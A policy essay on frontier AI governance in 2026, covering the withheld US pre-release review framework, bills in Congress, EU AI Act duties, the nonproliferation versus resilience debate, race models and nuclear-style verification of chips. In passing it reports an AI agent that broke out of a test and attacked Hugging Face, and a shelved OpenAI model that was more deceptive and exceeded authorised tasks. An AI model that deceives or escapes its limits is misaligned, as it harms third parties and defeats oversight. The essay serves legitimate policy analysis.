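Officials finished the AI pre-release review framework by the start of August but did not publish it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents. The government found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld all of them, including the seven-page framework (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*, 2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides had reached an agreement on the request in September.

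Some secrecy is justified because attackers could learn what to look for from a detailed list of the abilities that worry the NSA. The Atlantic Council accepts this for technical details, but wants the government to publish the criteria for restricting a company, the notice the company will get and how it can appeal. It would also require a written finding of harm and have emergency orders expire after 30 days unless new evidence supports renewing them. These modest requirements would not reveal how to carry out an attack.

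Without such rules, nobody outside government can tell whether officials are weighing the danger to the public or something else. Conner imagines an administration that gives one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or holds back the rival of a company the president's family has invested in. There is no evidence that either has happened. But Anthropic was already in court with the Defense Department over the company's designation as a security risk, and the public cannot check whether that dispute affected what happened in June.

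The US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models is the obvious independent judge, but it is weak. N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad* reports that the centre has no permanent head, has stopped publishing its findings and gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

The review also begins late. IAPS, a think tank, urged the NSA to consider dangers other than cyberattacks, and models that developers keep for internal use. The attack on Hugging Face a few weeks later came mostly from such a model.

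### Bills in Congress and duties in the European Union

Anthropic, despite its experience in June, wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a clear and fair law. Three major proposals in Congress would allow this. Transformer (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, reports that each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place. They differ in what else they demand:

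- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

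Requiring approval before release would not have protected Hugging Face, but evaluators inside OpenAI might have asked why nobody was monitoring the test. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would cover failures such as an agent breaking out of a test. It seems not to cover a model that does what a criminal asks, so it would leave harm from misuse to the regulator. That division is sensible because it is hard to hold a developer liable for a criminal's misuse.

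*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans 2024) offers a reason to rely more on liability. It models two competing versions of a technology, either of which may turn out to be harmful, and society learns which only by using them. Banning one in advance can therefore block a version that would have proved harmless or improved enough to be worth its harm. Liability after the fact often works better because it leads users and researchers to take possible harm into account without a ban.

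Two assumptions in Gans's model fit frontier AI badly. The first is that harm can be discovered only through adoption, but AISI learned a great deal about GPT-6.2 Astra without waiting for criminals to use it. The second is that firms can switch to the other technology in the next period, but nobody can recall an open-weight model. Gans also limits the largest possible harm to twice the value of one step of technical progress, which leaves out catastrophes that no developer could pay for.

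The European Union's AI Act, already in force, presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer can release the model without permission, but must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

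These duties cover more of the ways a model can spread than the American framework does, and developers can read them. The duty to guard against theft is especially important because stolen parameters mostly endanger people other than the developer's customers. But a recall works only if the model runs on its developer's own computers. For models that have already been published, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) looks to other chokepoints.

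Compensation is weaker in the EU. A revised directive, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, extends strict liability for defective products to software. It covers individuals who suffer injury, damage to their property or loss of their data, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not claim under it.

The American bills may not become law. Any that Congress does not pass by early January will expire, and supporters will have to reintroduce them. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will then control both chambers, with 56 of the 100 senators, and more than half of voters said in an exit poll that AI and data centres weighed heavily in their choice. Most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature.

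### Restraint by the companies

Developers have also held models back without being ordered to. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) cites a report that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

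OpenAI gave something up by shelving the model, but the decision also served its own interests, since customers don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. Shelving it did little to stop the spread of dangerous abilities, because GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November and was the cheaper of the two models that broke into Zero Energy. OpenAI reported that it had strengthened its safeguards before releasing Astra models, after early tests in which it could not rule out what it defines as a "Critical" level of cyber risk.

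Anthropic's delay was more plainly meant to benefit outsiders. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, though smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also stopped general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

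*Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. A small figure is plausible because Anthropic's researchers are still working and its competitors are still training.

The estimate shouldn't count too heavily against the delay, since better security would make theft less likely whether or not it slowed anyone down. But it shows how little the public can gain when only one company waits. Anthropic bears all the losses from its six-week delay, while its rivals can use the time to catch up. A rule that held back all the leading developers for the same six weeks would probably gain much more time, and no company would lose its place.

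### The argument for AI nonproliferation

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that governments should limit the spread of powerful AI much as they limit the spread of nuclear material. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

The case for limiting the release and spread of frontier AI models starts from the claim that advanced models will let small groups do damage that once took a state or a team of experts. An AI that reasons like a skilled virologist could guide someone through making a pandemic virus, and another could attack a power grid. The Zero Energy results make the claim hard to dismiss for cyberattacks. For biology, its strength depends on how much of the difficulty lies in knowledge, which a model can supply, and how much in laboratory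 skill.

The argument also depends on there being people who want to cause such damage and cannot be deterred. The threat of retaliation can deter a government with nuclear weapons because it has cities to lose, but a terrorist group may have no territory and may welcome retaliation. The historical evidence partly supports this. In the 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make anthrax and killed people with nerve gas. Few groups have tried to cause such damage, but if a capable model is cheap, a few may be enough to cause it.

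The next premise is that defenders can't keep up with attackers. If they could, wide release would be safe, because everyone would gain protection as fast as attackers gained weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that they can't, because a virus can spread before anyone has made a vaccine, and power stations and hospitals run old software that they are slow to repair. The cases differ most on this premise. The NCSC thought ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it saw, but nobody has an equivalent defence against a new pandemic.

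However serious the danger, controls are justified only if they can work, so the strategy depends on scarce inputs. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can make, and the finished parameters can be kept on well-guarded computers. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments track the chips, protect the parameters from theft, and require safeguards and customer checks for the most dangerous abilities. They argue that rival powers can cooperate on this because neither the United States nor China gains if terrorists get a pandemic virus, and they note that the superpowers cooperated against nuclear proliferation during the Cold War.

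If all these claims hold, the conclusion follows for any ability that would let a small group kill very large numbers of people, but not for AI in general. A control on every capable model would need a separate defence.

### Resilience and the replies

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject nonproliferation in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They prefer resilience, by which they mean strengthening society's defences so that misuse does less harm whoever has the technology.

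Some critics expect limits on frontier models to fail because models keep getting cheaper to train. Suppose the cost of training a model with a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that costs $1 billion today would then cost about $4 million in five years, which thousands of companies and some criminals could afford. To stop all of them, governments would have to monitor far more computers in far more countries. Uranium enrichment has never become cheaper nearly that fast, which is an important reason nuclear controls have lasted.

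Supporters of nonproliferation can accept this and still want the five-year delay, because a delay is useful if defenders use it. If open-weight models trail by eight months, an organisation that needs six months to fix its systems can finish before most attackers have the ability. One that needs 18 months is exposed for ten months instead of 18. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos 5 to people who defend software follows this reasoning, as does the companies' silence about the cryptographic weaknesses they found.

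Limits can also hold back defenders, as Hugging Face found in July when safeguards on commercial models blocked its investigation. When the government restricts a model to approved partners, a bank on the list can use it to look for flaws, while a small hospital that is not on the list cannot. Executive Order 14409 directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Whether officials have provided this help matters more to those hospitals than the 30-day review does.

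Narayanan and Kapoor's second objection is that limits concentrate power. If only a few companies may build or hold advanced models, those companies and the officials who supervise them gain influence over everyone else, and a flaw in one widely used model can affect all the products built on it. The events of June lend this objection considerable support. A single order to one company cut off users around the world, and Sobhan reports that European lawmakers spoke of an American "kill switch". Published criteria and the right to appeal would reduce the danger of abuse but would not increase the number of developers.

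Critics of nonproliferation also argue that it takes attention and money away from defence and gives governments a false sense of security. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected protection against AI's risks. Supporters reply that governments can do both, and Executive Order 14409 ordered both. It told agencies to harden their computers and set up a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws, and also to review new models. Money is limited, but protecting a few developers' model parameters from theft costs far less than repairing the software of a whole economy.

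For cyberattacks, the evidence of 2026 favours resilience, with short limits on release where defenders are ready to use the time. Open-weight models will probably match the abilities of today's frontier models within about a year, and most victims could protect themselves with known methods. Pandemic viruses are a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor, because a vaccine takes months to make and deliver even when a government has prepared well. Resilience can still help, since companies that make DNA to order can refuse suspicious requests, which stops an attacker whichever model gave the advice. But if that check fails, millions of people could be infected before any other defence is ready, so the case for keeping the ability to help create such viruses out of open-weight models for as long as possible is much stronger.

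## Proposals for an international AI agreement modelled on nuclear control

A government can keep a dangerous ability out of the models its own companies publish, but it has no authority over companies abroad. If it slows its own developers, foreign ones may overtake them. Many researchers have therefore looked to nuclear history for an international solution. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history.

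### Why one country cannot remove the risk alone

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, model two states that are racing to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each state has a research ability *x* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety work takes resources away from speed, so a state's performance in the race is *k = x − s*. The chance that state A beats state B is:

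*1 / (1 + e^(−m(k_A − k_B)))*

The number *m* measures how decisive the race is. If *m* is 0, winning is pure luck, and if *m* is very large, the slightest lead guarantees victory. The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves both states with nothing. If the technology works, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *η*, where *η* measures how much a state minds its rival winning.

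If the two states are equally able and know it, each chooses a safety level of *2/(mη)* or 1, whichever is lower, and neither can gain by changing its level alone. The table uses illustrative values of *m* = 5 and *η* = 0.9.

| What the states do | Chance of disaster | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 56% | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| A becomes fully safe, but B doesn't know | 52% | 0.10 | 0.42 |
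| A becomes fully safe, and B adjusts | 14% | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Both are fully safe | 0% | 0.55 | 0.55 |

A cannot eliminate the danger alone, because B keeps cutting corners on safety. But A's restraint does far more good if B knows about it and believes it will last, because B then has less need to hurry. Even A ends up better off than in the race, so it has a selfish reason to want its restraint verified. However, B would rather exploit a careful rival (0.61) than be equally careful (0.55), so a promise by both to be fully safe will not hold unless each can catch the other cheating.

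Knowing a rival's abilities has a less predictable effect. A state that learns it is far behind may stop taking risks because it would probably lose anyway, but two states that learn they are close will take more. In the paper's main example, public knowledge of both sides' abilities makes the race safer than secrecy when *m* is below about 6, and more dangerous when *m* is higher.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Cold War to illustrate how a race can intensify either because rivals hide their progress or because they know they are close. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40, and it discovered that the Soviets had four. Secrecy had made that race worse. But when the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, the United States knew it was close behind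 and rushed to launch its own within four months. These cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they hardly test it, and nobody knows how decisive winning the AI race would be. They still suggest that a treaty requiring the United States and China to reveal their progress could backfire if both believed that a lead of a few months would decide the race.

The race in the model also becomes more dangerous if the losing state's tests can cause a disaster too. Each state then gets less of the benefit of its own caution, so it takes less care. This version fits AI better, since the AI model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was still being tested.

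### When competition and resources make a race safer

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. In the model, more competitors make the race more dangerous. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry as a whole spends more on speed and less on safety.

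Firms keep racing to build AGI once there are more than a critical number of them, even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda (UChicago Harris, 2026) explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. Tan addresses the same puzzle for governments in *The Suicide Region*. Standard investment theory predicts that governments would wait when the outcome is so uncertain, yet the United States and China are speeding up.

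Below a critical number of competing firms, giving each firm more resources makes AGI arrive sooner but less likely to end in catastrophe, because firms use part of them for safety. Above that number, extra resources increase the danger. A chip shortage could therefore do harm if it affects only a few leading developers that would have used some of the chips for safety research. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see more promise in having fewer competitors, binding commitments to go slowly, or a cautious public project.

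This is a good argument for bringing the leading developers into one agreement, or even one project. But it leaves open who should control that project, and having fewer developers gives each one more power over everyone else.

### Four designs

The main proposals differ in what they would control and in whom they would have to persuade.

| Design | What it controls | Who joins | How others could detect cheating |
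|---|---|---|---|
| Nonproliferation treaty with rules of use | The spread of advanced AI and its inputs beyond a few powers | The leading powers, and countries that give up advanced AI in return for its benefits | Export records, chip registers and intelligence |
| Inspection agency | How all members, including the leaders, develop AI | Every country with large data centres | Declarations, usage reports and visits |
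| International monopoly | All development at the frontier | Ideally everyone, with national projects closed or merged | Any large project outside the monopoly is a violation |
| Joint commercial project | The members' own shared system | The United States and its allies, with others free to join | Members can see inside the project, but nobody inspects outsiders |

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, regard a nonproliferation treaty as the only multilateral design with a strong precedent for a powerful military technology. The leading powers would keep advanced AI and agree on norms for its use. Other countries would forgo it in return for compensation, which could include access to models hosted on the leaders' computers. The leaders have reason to join because the treaty would protect their position without opening their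 laboratories to inspectors.

An AI treaty modelled on nuclear control would do little to stop the race among the few leading powers. It works best if extra power eventually stops being worth the extra risk. Nuclear weapons reached that point once the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after any attack, because more warheads then added little. If every improvement in AI keeps bringing a new advantage, the leading powers could cause a disaster on their own.

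An inspection agency could address that danger only if the United States and China let it in. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case in which major powers accepted verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute. Major powers gave up biological weapons when they already had nuclear ones. The 1972 treaty on missile defences restricted a technology that did not yet work well, and the United States left the treaty when the technology began to look practical.

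*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) cites the INF Treaty as an example of extremely intrusive verification. The 1987 treaty abolished a whole class of American and Soviet missiles and let each side inspect the other's bases. Great powers can evidently tolerate inspectors. But both sides kept other nuclear missiles, so the treaty did not require them to give up something they could not replace, whereas a limit on AI might.

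An international monopoly would revive the idea behind the Acheson–Lilienthal report, with one body doing all the most advanced work. Inspectors would not have to find out what a national project was for, because any national project of that size would be illegal. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that a monopoly with a large technical lead might discourage others from trying to compete. However, countries would have to give up more independence than under any other design, and a theft or a bad decision at the single developer could affect the whole world. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that it is too early to say which design is most feasible.

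### The Intelsat model

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) offers a precedent that was put into practice. Intelsat was an international organisation that owned the first global communications satellite system. The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system and hired other companies to build it. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969.

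Members voted in proportion to their expected use, which gave the United States 60.1% at the start and a guaranteed minimum of 50.5%. Nothing could pass without its consent, but 14 kinds of important decision also needed a further 12.5% of the votes from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the United States had to win over some Europeans. If members could not agree within 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% for decisions on subjects such as budgets and launches, so the Europeans could only delay them.

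The United States could have built the system alone, but it accepted these limits to win influence in developing countries. Its allies accepted American control because they had no realistic alternative and were given the technical information and a promise to renegotiate. New terms in 1973 limited the American vote to 40%. Intelsat became a private company in 2001, after competition grew and the Cold War ended.

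The voting rules are the most useful part for AI because they show how a leading country can keep a veto and still give its partners real influence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a similar American-led partnership of allied governments and companies, which would train frontier models at highly secure sites.

Intelsat is a weaker precedent on safety, because satellites did not endanger the countries that stayed out. The Soviet Union started a rival system in 1971, but it remained small, whereas Chinese AI developers are already a strong second to the Americans. An allied project would end the race among its members but might intensify the one with China. People in countries outside the project would have no more say over its risks than they have over OpenAI's. Forethought claims only that Intelsat should be considered alongside more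 familiar models, not that a joint project is the right approach.

### What inspectors would count

Nuclear inspectors measure plutonium and uranium. Inspectors under an AI agreement would need something comparable to measure, and the candidates are chips, data centres and model parameters. A thief would want the parameters, but they are hard to keep count of because anyone who has them can make another copy and leave the original intact. Chips are easier to track because they are physical objects that can carry serial numbers, and training a frontier model takes so many of them that the data centre and its power supply are hard to hide.

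Laws and proposals often set a threshold for the computation used in training. Belfield describes 10²⁶ arithmetic operations as an emerging standard for extra scrutiny, about five times what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ in 100 days, so a training run of that length would need about 29,000 such chips to reach the threshold.

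Inspectors could find such a run by checking only a sample of a country's chips. In one scheme that Belfield describes, an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to chips chosen at random. A chip busy with an undeclared run fails to answer in time, and the auditor learns nothing about the content of the work. If a country has a million registered chips and secretly uses 29,000 of them, 100 challenges have about a 95% chance of reaching at least one of the 29,000. A late answer could also have an innocent cause, so it would start an inquiry rather than prove a violation.

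The calculation fails if chips are missing from the register, because an auditor cannot challenge chips that were smuggled or that a country made in secret. Nuclear inspectors had the same problem in Iraq before 1991.

Inspectors could also miss a training run that is dangerous despite staying below the threshold. If better methods reduced the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds a year, a model that once took 29,000 chips would take about 1,100 after three years. An AI agreement would have to keep lowering its threshold, and each reduction would subject more companies and universities that pose no danger to the agreement.

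An agreement's effectiveness also depends on what it counts as a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of a rule requiring states to evaluate a powerful model's risks to international security before deploying it widely. Inspectors could check compliance by comparing release dates with test reports. But no rule about release would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face.

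### Detecting a violation in time

Finding a violation helps only if governments can still stop it. Suppose inspectors check each site every 30 days and governments need another 60 days to agree on what to do. If a secret training run takes 100 days, they have at least 10 days left to act, but a cheater with twice as many chips could finish in 50 days, before governments have agreed. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that any proposal must compare these periods and show that other states could disrupt the project.

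*Superintelligence Strategy*, as Hatz describes it, proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which rival powers deter one another from seeking dominance by threatening to attack essential AI infrastructure. Such a threat needs no treaty, but a government acting on a false alarm might start a war. The threat would also make countries reluctant to list their data centres for inspectors, much as the bombing of Iran's declared nuclear sites gave governments a reason to hide their own.

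In *Proving the Negative* (War on the Rocks, 2026), Daley examines a possible deal between the United States and China. The deal would forbid either side from starting a training run above a set amount of computation without declaring it in advance. Both could continue such runs, but each would have warning of the other's.

Daley mainly argues that solving one problem with such a deal can make another worse. Usage logs that prove what a data centre did not do may also show a rival how the best models there work. If negotiators limit access to protect those secrets, they leave more doubt about compliance, which opponents at home can use to demand more inspections. Better AI helps inspectors catch cheating, but it also helps them infer secrets from the same records. The deal also depends on both sides expecting any lead to be temporary, because a country that expected its lead to last would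 have little reason to give warning.

Computer code may make it easier to check compliance without exposing secrets. Lawfare reports that the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated a check in which all sides read the code, then run it on private data that none of them reveals to the others. The code can erase everything except the agreed answer, which a human inspector cannot do. However, the organisations in the demonstration wanted it to succeed. A government that intends to cheat could feed the code false data, so inspectors would still need a way to confirm that the data came from the machines.

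### Stopping at the chip factory

Governments could also pause AI development by controlling the supply of chips. Each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between six and 59 manufacturers, according to Belfield, while many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies. In the most extreme case, only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print tiny circuits with extreme ultraviolet light.

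Belfield proposes first giving every advanced chip a unique number and registering its owner, then adding random audits and built-in features such as location tracking. Countries would have to regulate frontier AI to an internationally certified standard before they could import advanced chips. This condition would give governments a strong incentive to join and would not rely on finding every violator afterwards.

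Halting chip production would not affect the chips already in use. If the world had 10 million suitable chips, they could support more than 300 simultaneous training runs of 29,000 chips each. A pause would therefore need rules for existing data centres as well as for factories. Features built into new chips would take years to become widespread, and a government that owns a data centre would have time to look for ways to disable those features.

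The chokepoint may also not last. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that controlling chips may depend on countries such as China not developing their own production. Restrictions give those countries a reason to develop it, just as Pakistan pursued a second route to a bomb after losing the first. A threat to cut off supplies is more useful for securing an agreement while the buyer has no alternative than as the only means of keeping that agreement in force.

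### Lessons from nuclear verification

Panda thinks writers on AI often confuse two kinds of nuclear verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that nuclear material within a country stays in civilian use. In arms control, governments check one another's compliance with limits they have negotiated, and each treaty has its own methods. The missile inspections under the INF Treaty were highly intrusive, while the network that detects nuclear tests works entirely from a distance.

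An American–Chinese limit on AI training would be an arms-control agreement. A neutral agency might help to run it, but each government would want to see the evidence itself. The best-known slogan, an "IAEA for AI", therefore fits a body that polices companies and smaller powers better than it fits a deal between rivals.

Panda values good verification partly because it helps governments avoid worst-case thinking. Uncertainty about a rival's abilities can push a government into costly reactions, as it did in the missile race of the 1950s. But no inspection system removes all doubt, so negotiators have to decide how much to accept. Daley sees the 1963 dispute over test-ban inspections as a disagreement about this, and AI negotiators will face the same choice about small training runs.

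They will also have to settle many tedious definitions, such as what counts as one training run when a developer improves the same model for months. This work can begin before leaders are ready to negotiate. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to try out methods for verifying a limit on the size of explosions. The treaty that set the limit took effect two years later. Panda proposes an exchange between nuclear and AI experts for a similar purpose.

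The main obstacles in nuclear arms control have been political. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) gives the example of the START treaties, which let American and Russian inspectors check each other's arsenals until Russia stopped allowing visits in 2023, although the methods had not failed. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable technical problems of checking AI chips would be no worse than those that nuclear negotiators managed. That may be right for large training runs today, but it has less bearing on whether governments would sign an agreement, or on dangerous models that need few chips.

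### How far the nuclear analogy holds

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (War on the Rocks, 2026), Gibbons criticises the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. An elected president, whom Congress can remove, controls US nuclear weapons, while the executives who decide when to release a powerful AI model answer to investors. The military also guards nuclear weapons closely, whereas AI companies make money by getting as many people as possible to use their models. Gibbons takes the break-in at Hugging Face as evidence that AI will be harder to control than nuclear weapons.

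Both differences are real, but private ownership can also make control easier. A company has to obey the law wherever it does business, whereas a government can break a treaty and dare others to punish it. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that even countries far behind in technology can impose billion-dollar fines on multinational firms. This advantage may disappear if governments take over AI development because of its importance, as they did with nuclear weapons.

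A more serious difference is that AI is spreading through nearly every industry, whereas ordinary people never handle enriched uranium and most countries can do without an enrichment plant. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects to the nuclear framework for this reason. If the chips that run hospitals and banks can also train a dangerous model, governments will not accept a treaty that denies them those chips. They might accept one that limits only very large concentrations of chips, or one that lets them use a model without receiving its parameters.

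Software is also harder to inspect than physical weapons. Counting missiles leaves them as powerful as before, but a cyber weapon depends on the victim not knowing about the flaw it exploits, so a government that shows its cyber weapons to inspectors may destroy their value. Destroying a model in front of witnesses also does not prove that no copies remain. Limits on making models are therefore more practical than promises to give them up.

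Politicians may struggle to agree on any limit. A Foreign Affairs essay that Minval Politika republished in Russian notes that AI has had no event like the bombing of Hiroshima to turn fear into political action. It also says that people who cite the nuclear regime tend to exaggerate its success. The doubts about how many bombs the Non-Proliferation Treaty prevented support this claim.

Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because nuclear history offers concepts for thinking about rivalry and examples of failures to avoid. One study in the review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. Any AI agreement that preserves one country's lead will meet the same objection. Using history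 this way is sounder than copying the International Atomic Energy Agency on the assumption that chips can be controlled like uranium.

### Diplomacy in 2026

According to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from all the major AI companies asked on July 28, 2026 for American support for tools that would help the world deliberately pace the automation of AI research. Their request is consistent with the race models, in which a company that fears being overtaken can sincerely want a limit that also binds its rivals.

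Governments have so far agreed on much less. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. The Next Web reported that month that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China, the two governments whose race matters most, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

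Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. Nuclear history suggests which parts of that are realistic. Governments adopted a treaty on reporting reactor accidents five months after Chernobyl, because it required them only to share information. They took 23 years after the first atomic explosion to agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it let the leading powers keep their weapons. A year may be enough to set up incident alerts that include the United States and China, but probably not to agree on limits, checked by inspectors, on what either country builds.
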